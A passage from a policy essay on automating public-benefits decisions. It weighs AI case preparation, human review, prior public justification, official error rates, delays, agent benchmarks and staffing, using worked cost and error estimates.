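Most of these rules focus on the reviewer's powers. Only the voluntary EDPS checklist limits the reviewer's workload and covers how many errors the reviewer catches. An agency could comply with several of the other rules and still give its caseworker 240 claims a day. Canada's directive covers software that only assists an official, so a Canadian department can't avoid it by adding a human sign-off.

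The six-month minimum for keeping logs under the AI Act is also short. In the earlier example of a defect affecting people who rarely appeal, the office took 41 weeks to notice the pattern. An office that deleted logs after six months would have lost the records of the first people it wrongly refused by then. Other laws may require offices to keep logs longer, and storage is cheap enough that they should do so anyway.

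Those logs could also settle whether a person made the decision. If they show that the caseworker never opened the shop assistant's form, she has good evidence that he didn't decide her claim. An office that relies on quick sign-off therefore has a reason not to log what its reviewers do, unless the law requires it to.

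## Choosing between less autonomy, stronger review and no automation

A benefits office that finds its sign-off catches few errors can limit AI to preparing cases, or keep automated decisions and spend more on checking them. It can also refuse to use any system that nobody has justified in public. Or it can conclude that its own officials make more mistakes than the software does, and automate more after rigorous tests. There is a good argument for each option, and the best one may depend on whether the office is renewing a benefit or refusing it.

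### Letting AI prepare cases, or paying for better checks

The prepare-and-decide split lets an official look for facts before there is a proposal to defend. The office can also switch to a better model without reconsidering who may refuse a claim. But the Colorado trial found no measurable time saving, so an office can't assume the split will save enough time to cover its cost.

Better-resourced review could cost less because reviewers need to look only where errors are likely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates two ways of doing this for American food assistance. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest. They spend ten minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. In the second, they also spend five minutes on each discrepancy that a language model flags.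 The simulation assumes that the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, 80% of its flags are right, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check.

On these assumptions, ranking by risk alone typically costs about seven times as much as combining it with flags. The combination gets 26 of 27 jurisdictions below a payment error rate of 6%, the level at which states must pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. Flags alone get 19 below that rate, or between 14 and 27 depending on which errors the model can detect. It can't detect a job that the claimant never mentioned, for example. These costs exclude building the system. Michigan has begun using an AI tool that helps staff check food assistance cases line by line before payment, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

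The money for this kind of review comes with an incentive to reduce only some errors. The payment error rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits, but leaves out households that a state wrongly turned away. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that states face no penalty for a high rate of improper denials. A state could therefore pay for excellent review and escape the penalty while doing nothing for people it wrongly refused. Managers worried about the 6% limit might even prefer to refuse doubtful claims.

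### Justifying a system before using it

Green thinks that both approaches start too late, because the agency has already chosen the software. Under his proposal for institutional oversight, an agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests justify trusting the algorithm:

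| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly automatic | Mostly or wholly human |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly human | Wholly human |

In the two "mostly or wholly human" cells, the agency may use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency must show that the oversight works in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the oversight. It then publishes its case and waits for approval. For local government, Green's model is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule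 and must respond to the comments it receives.

Robodebt shows how valuable this could be. The proposal that went to Australia's Cabinet didn't mention income averaging. Green's process would have required the department to publish its method, and people with irregular earnings, such as students with summer jobs, could have explained what was wrong with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly argues that too many leaders in American states consider how to use AI without first asking whether they should. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, where legislatures delegate power to expert agencies for limited purposes and courts require the agencies' true reasons even when judges can't assess the decision itself. He is writing about using AI to govern AI,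 but a benefits office could also seek approval for one narrow use at a time.

Public approval has its own weaknesses. Benefit claimants are usually a minority, and often an unpopular one, so a council might approve a harsh fraud system. Chen and colleagues also found that even a person who barely checks the algorithm makes it seem fairer, so people may approve a bad system.

Another problem is that agencies have to justify new software, while an office that refuses claims by hand can carry on without showing that its officials are accurate. Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still change its existing practice, but his process doesn't require it to.

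### How often officials get decisions wrong

The case for wider automation depends on how bad the present system is, and the figures quoted for this need some care. Magesh and colleagues state that 44% of denials of American food assistance are incorrect. They cite the Department of Agriculture's case and procedural error rate, which Ho and colleagues give as 34% in 2019 and 45% in 2023. A denial is improper under this measure if the decision was inaccurate or if the state followed the wrong procedure, for example by giving inadequate notice. The figure therefore doesn't show that 44% of refused households qualified for food assistance. A family whose income was too high to qualify would still be included if its denial letter was defective.

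The measure may also include software errors, because states such as Texas and California already use fixed-rule programs to work out eligibility.

Magesh and colleagues give an error rate of 20–40% for workers' compensation at the US Department of Labor. They cite *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, but the report number they give doesn't match that title. The report's summary doesn't contain this error rate. It attributes 32% of the overpayments identified in 2006 to claims examiners' mistakes, which is a share of overpayments, not of claims. The department put improper payments at 0.04%, and GAO thought the true figure might be much higher.

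GAO's *Office Of Workers' Compensation Programs* (2002) does contain a number in the quoted range. Appeal bodies reversed or sent back about 25% of some 8,100 appealed decisions because of problems with how the office had weighed evidence or handled files, and another 6% because the claimant had produced new evidence. As in Michigan, appealed decisions are more likely to be wrong than others, so the 25% can't be applied to all claims. The office received about 174,000 new injury claims in fiscal year 2000.

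Random samples are a better guide. GAO reviewed a sample of 200 claims from another Labor Department programme, for people made ill by nuclear weapons work, and estimated that 10% of claims had inconsistencies. These included errors in letters, which may not have changed the outcome. For unemployment insurance, federal auditors review 60 to 100 decisions from each state every quarter and score them on fact-finding, use of the law and written reasons. A decision needs 95 points out of 100 to pass, and a state meets the standard if 75% of its decisions pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met this standard 52% of the time from 2010 to 2019. New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5% of the time.

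These figures show that officials often make decisions badly, but not how often people wrongly go without money as a result. They also don't show that software would do better, because nobody has put software through the same audits. An agency could do this fairly easily by mixing automated decisions into the sample without telling the auditors which ones they are.

### The cost of waiting

Officials can also harm people by deciding too slowly. Before the pandemic, American states made about 90% of first unemployment payments within three weeks. That share fell to nearly 50% and didn't rise above 80% again until 2023. Early in the pandemic, around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days. As of 2017, injured American veterans who appealed over disability benefits waited five to seven years on average. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 7% died while waiting.

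Delay and error can be roughly compared by how much money each withholds. If 1,000 eligible people are each owed 400 euros a month, making them wait an extra week holds back about 92,000 euros. A person whose wrongful refusal takes six months to correct goes without 2,400 euros. The extra week therefore withholds as much money as wrongly refusing about 38 people. Those 38 are probably worse off, since six months without the money is harder to survive than one week. But avoiding a handful of errors does not justify making everybody wait two months.

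Caseloads are also about to grow, because American food assistance and Medicaid will require more frequent checks in 2027 that people still qualify. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reports that states are giving some of this work to AI. It warns that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two application forms, can lead to eligible people being removed from the programs.

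### What tests of agents leave out

Good tests would settle much of the argument over automation, but the published ones don't fit public-sector casework. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, and experts validated the method. They wanted a benchmark to link tasks into a process, as in real casework, to use realistic work from the public sector or work under similar legal demands, and to report what the agent costs and whether it treats groups fairly. None of the benchmarks met all the criteria, and the biggest gaps were in public-sector relevance and the range of measures.

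This shows only that agents' scores are weak evidence of how well they do public work, not that they do it badly. The demand to test whole processes seems especially sensible, because an agent could answer every question about income limits correctly and still fail to ask for a missing payslip. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of the Michigan and Dutch failures often blame too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

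Agents can also be inconsistent. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that an agent can do well on a simple benchmark and still make mistakes when the phrasing changes. In a benefits office, two people with the same facts might get different answers because they worded their forms differently. Suppose an agent gets 95% of claims right on a single try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get about 77% of claims right on all five of five tries, but if it always failed the same claims, it would still get 95%. An office can't tell from a single run which kind of agent it has.

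Claimants already face inconsistent decisions from people. Magesh and colleagues describe American adjudication as "benefits roulette", in which the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. A model's inconsistency is easier to measure, because an office can run the same 500 claims through it five times with the wording changed. Repeating that test with caseworkers is harder because they may remember the claims.

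Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies have a legal duty to evaluate such systems, since due process depends partly on the risk of a wrong decision. The workload needn't be prohibitive. Suppose officials get 8% of a class of claims wrong and an agent gets 5% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an office would need about 1,050 claims decided by officials and another 1,050 decided by the agent. At 45 minutes per claim, fully re-examining all 2,100 would take about 1,600 hours, slightly more than one official's working year. The result would apply only to that class of claims and that version of the agent.

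### Three decisions compared

The choice becomes clearer with particular decisions. The examples here are a renewal for someone whose circumstances haven't changed, a refusal that depends on whether a friend is a "partner", and a debt raised because two databases disagree. The estimates rest on these assumptions, which are invented except where a source is given:

- **Time.** An official alone takes 12 minutes over a renewal and 45 over a refusal or debt. AI preparation cuts this to 6 and 30 minutes without affecting accuracy. Reviewing the software's proposal takes 5 minutes for a renewal and 20 for the others.
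- **Errors by software.** It is wrong in 0.1% of renewals, 15% of the refusals and 40% of the debts. The last figure is close to the 39% of people in HMRC's child benefit pilot who turned out to be eligible.
- **Errors by officials.** Those who decide for themselves get 1% of renewals and 8% of the refusals wrong. For debts they ask the person first. Of the people who owe nothing, 80% reply with proof, and officials mistakenly drop 5% of real debts.
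- **Review.** Reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct proposals. They catch half the errors in renewals and refusals, the rate that the food assistance simulation assumes for a ten-minute search. For debts they catch 37%, because HMRC's late payroll check cleared about that share of the eligible families in its first rollout.

For every 1,000 decisions, this gives:

| Arrangement | Unchanged renewal | Refusal over "partner" | Debt from matched data |
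|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 200 hours, 10 wrong | 750 hours, 80 wrong | 750 hours, 110 wrong |
| AI prepares, official decides | 100 hours, 10 wrong | 500 hours, 80 wrong | 500 hours, 110 wrong |
| Software decides, official reviews each | 83 hours, 10 wrong | 333 hours, 84 wrong | 333 hours, 258 wrong |
| Software decides, officials audit 2% | 4 hours, 1 wrong | 15 hours, 150 wrong | 15 hours, 400 wrong |
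| Can the office undo a mistake? | Usually, from the next payment | Back pay may come after an eviction | Easily before it collects, painfully afterwards |

For renewals, automation with an audit is best by a wide margin. The choice would change if software made more errors than officials. Software would make errors if many claimants recorded as "unchanged" had moved in with a partner, but an official reading the same file would miss this too. The office would do better to ask claimants about changes than to have officials approve renewals.

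For the refusals, the split and the strengthened review make almost the same number of errors, and the review takes 167 fewer hours. The review is therefore better on totals alone, but the two leave different people with the wrong result. Every proposal in this group is a refusal, so each of the 75 errors that reviewers miss leaves an eligible person without money. If officials who decide for themselves err equally in both directions, they wrongly refuse only 40. The split would then save 35 eligible people from refusal, with about five extra hours of work for each, but it would also pay about 30 more people who don't qualify.

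An office should choose the split if it considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment. It should also do so if its reviewers catch only 30% of errors, as in the experiments on quick review, because review would then leave 114 decisions wrong. The argument for the split fails if the AI's summaries push officials towards refusing so often that wrongful refusals rise from 40 to more than 75, because the office would then be spending more for a worse result.

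For debts, the most important step is asking the person about the mismatch. The split beats file review as long as more than 43% of the people who owe nothing reply with proof. Software can provide much of this benefit without an official, by sending the question and closing the case when someone sends a payslip that explains the mismatch. If that settled half the cases, the officials' work would fall from 500 hours to about 250. They would spend that time on disputed answers and on people who hadn't replied, since a missing reply doesn't prove whether someone owes money.

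Green's process would apply to whichever arrangement the office chose. Under his table, the office would probably automate the renewals, leave judgments about "partner" to people, and keep the debts with people until the matching had been shown to be accurate. If writing the justification took two staff 3,000 hours in all, an office making 52,000 refusals a year would spend about 58 hours per 1,000 refusals on it in the first year. Waiting for approval would lose more time. If approval took a year and AI preparation saved 15 minutes per refusal, the office would lose 13,000 hours of savings, the work of nearly nine officials. That is a good reason to set a deadline for approval, but not to skip approval for a debt system that might be wrong 40% of the time.

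### Automating grants but not refusals

A common compromise is to let software approve cases and send every possible refusal to a person, as Canada does with visitor records. Most people get a fast answer, and nobody loses money without an official looking at the case, but the software approves some payments it shouldn't.

An office that grants 900,000 of its million claims a year by hand, at 45 minutes each, would need 450 officials, who would cost 27 million euros at 40 euros an hour. A wrongful grant of 400 euros a month that lasts six months costs 2,400 euros. Automating the grants would therefore lose money if the software made over 11,250 more wrongful grants a year than officials would, or 1.25% of all grants. If the office took a year to notice each mistake, the limit would fall to about 0.6%.

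The error rate may also rise after testing, as people learn which answers lead to an automatic grant. Organised fraudsters can submit those answers thousands of times. During the pandemic, American states paid an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in fraudulent unemployment claims, 11% to 15% of all benefits paid, while overwhelmed staff were learning new systems. An office can limit the damage by sending a random share of apparently safe claims to officials before payment, and by capping the sum that software may grant.

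An office that automates grants also has to decide who bears the loss from mistaken payments. If it reclaims every one, an honest claimant who has already spent the money ends up in debt, as many Dutch parents did. If the office automates grants to protect people, it should probably write off its own errors when the claimant gave accurate information. This makes wrongful grants more expensive but keeps the policy from causing the harm it was meant to avoid.

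Granting an application can also harm someone other than the applicant. Estonia's automatic logging permits favoured forest owners but took no account of the surrounding green network. The rule works best for payments that affect only the claimant.

People whom the software doesn't approve face a subtler risk. If the caseworker never sees the easy claims, he may start to suspect that something is wrong with any claim that reaches him. The shop assistant would then wait longer than other claimants and face a more suspicious official. Mixing the random sample of safe claims into his queue, without labels, would help with this as well as with fraud.

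### Who is left to decide

Any plan that gives decisions back to officials needs enough officials to make them. Alaska had 142 staff deciding food assistance applications and reported that it needed nearly 200 to clear its backlog. In 2023 it met the 30-day deadline only 39% of the time. If AI preparation cut the work by a third, as in the comparison, about 133 staff could do the work that now needs 200, so Alaska would have enough. If it saved no work, as in Colorado, Alaska would still be almost 60 short.

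Hiring more staff is slow to help. Minnesota's unemployment agency calculated during the pandemic that it needed about 4,000 staff instead of 1,500, which its officials called impractical. Formal training for this work typically takes six to eight weeks, but assessing a claim can involve some 3,600 requirements. One employee in California still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. When California hired more people early in the pandemic, certain tasks took two to five times as long, because experienced staff had to stop their own work to train them.

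These figures are a serious objection to using the prepare-and-decide split for every decision. If an office requires a human decision in every case but lacks enough skilled staff, either a long queue will form or officials will quickly sign off on cases they are supposed to decide. Such an office has to reserve its officials for the decisions where they make the most difference. In the comparison, those are contested refusals and disputed debts, not renewals.

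Automation may make those officials harder to find. New caseworkers usually learn on simple claims, and if software takes all of these, their first case may be one like the shop assistant's. AI preparation could have a similar effect. Magesh and colleagues observed that newer adjudicators struggle to learn to write good questions, and hoped that a tool that drafts questions would help them become competent sooner. It might, but someone who always starts from the tool's draft may never learn to notice which questions are missing.

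There is little evidence that AI preparation erodes caseworkers' skill. Spatola's research on growing reliance on AI tools doesn't establish what happens to benefits officials over several years, and the Colorado trial was too short to show such a decline. An office could find out by testing its staff on the same kinds of claims, without AI, before it introduces the tool and every year afterwards.

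Having officials practise deciding claims without AI summaries is a precaution that adds fairly little work. If they decide one claim in ten from the original documents, and each of these takes 45 minutes instead of 30, their total workload rises by 5%. These claims can also serve as a comparison group for checking whether AI summaries are changing outcomes.

The office also needs enough staff to decide cases by hand if it has to switch the software off. An office that has gone from 500 officials to 50 can't return to manual decisions within a week, or even within the two months it takes to train new staff. Its managers may keep a faulty system running because the alternative is to pay nobody. Before letting experienced staff go, the office should work out which payments it could continue automatically during a shutdown and how many people it would need for the rest.
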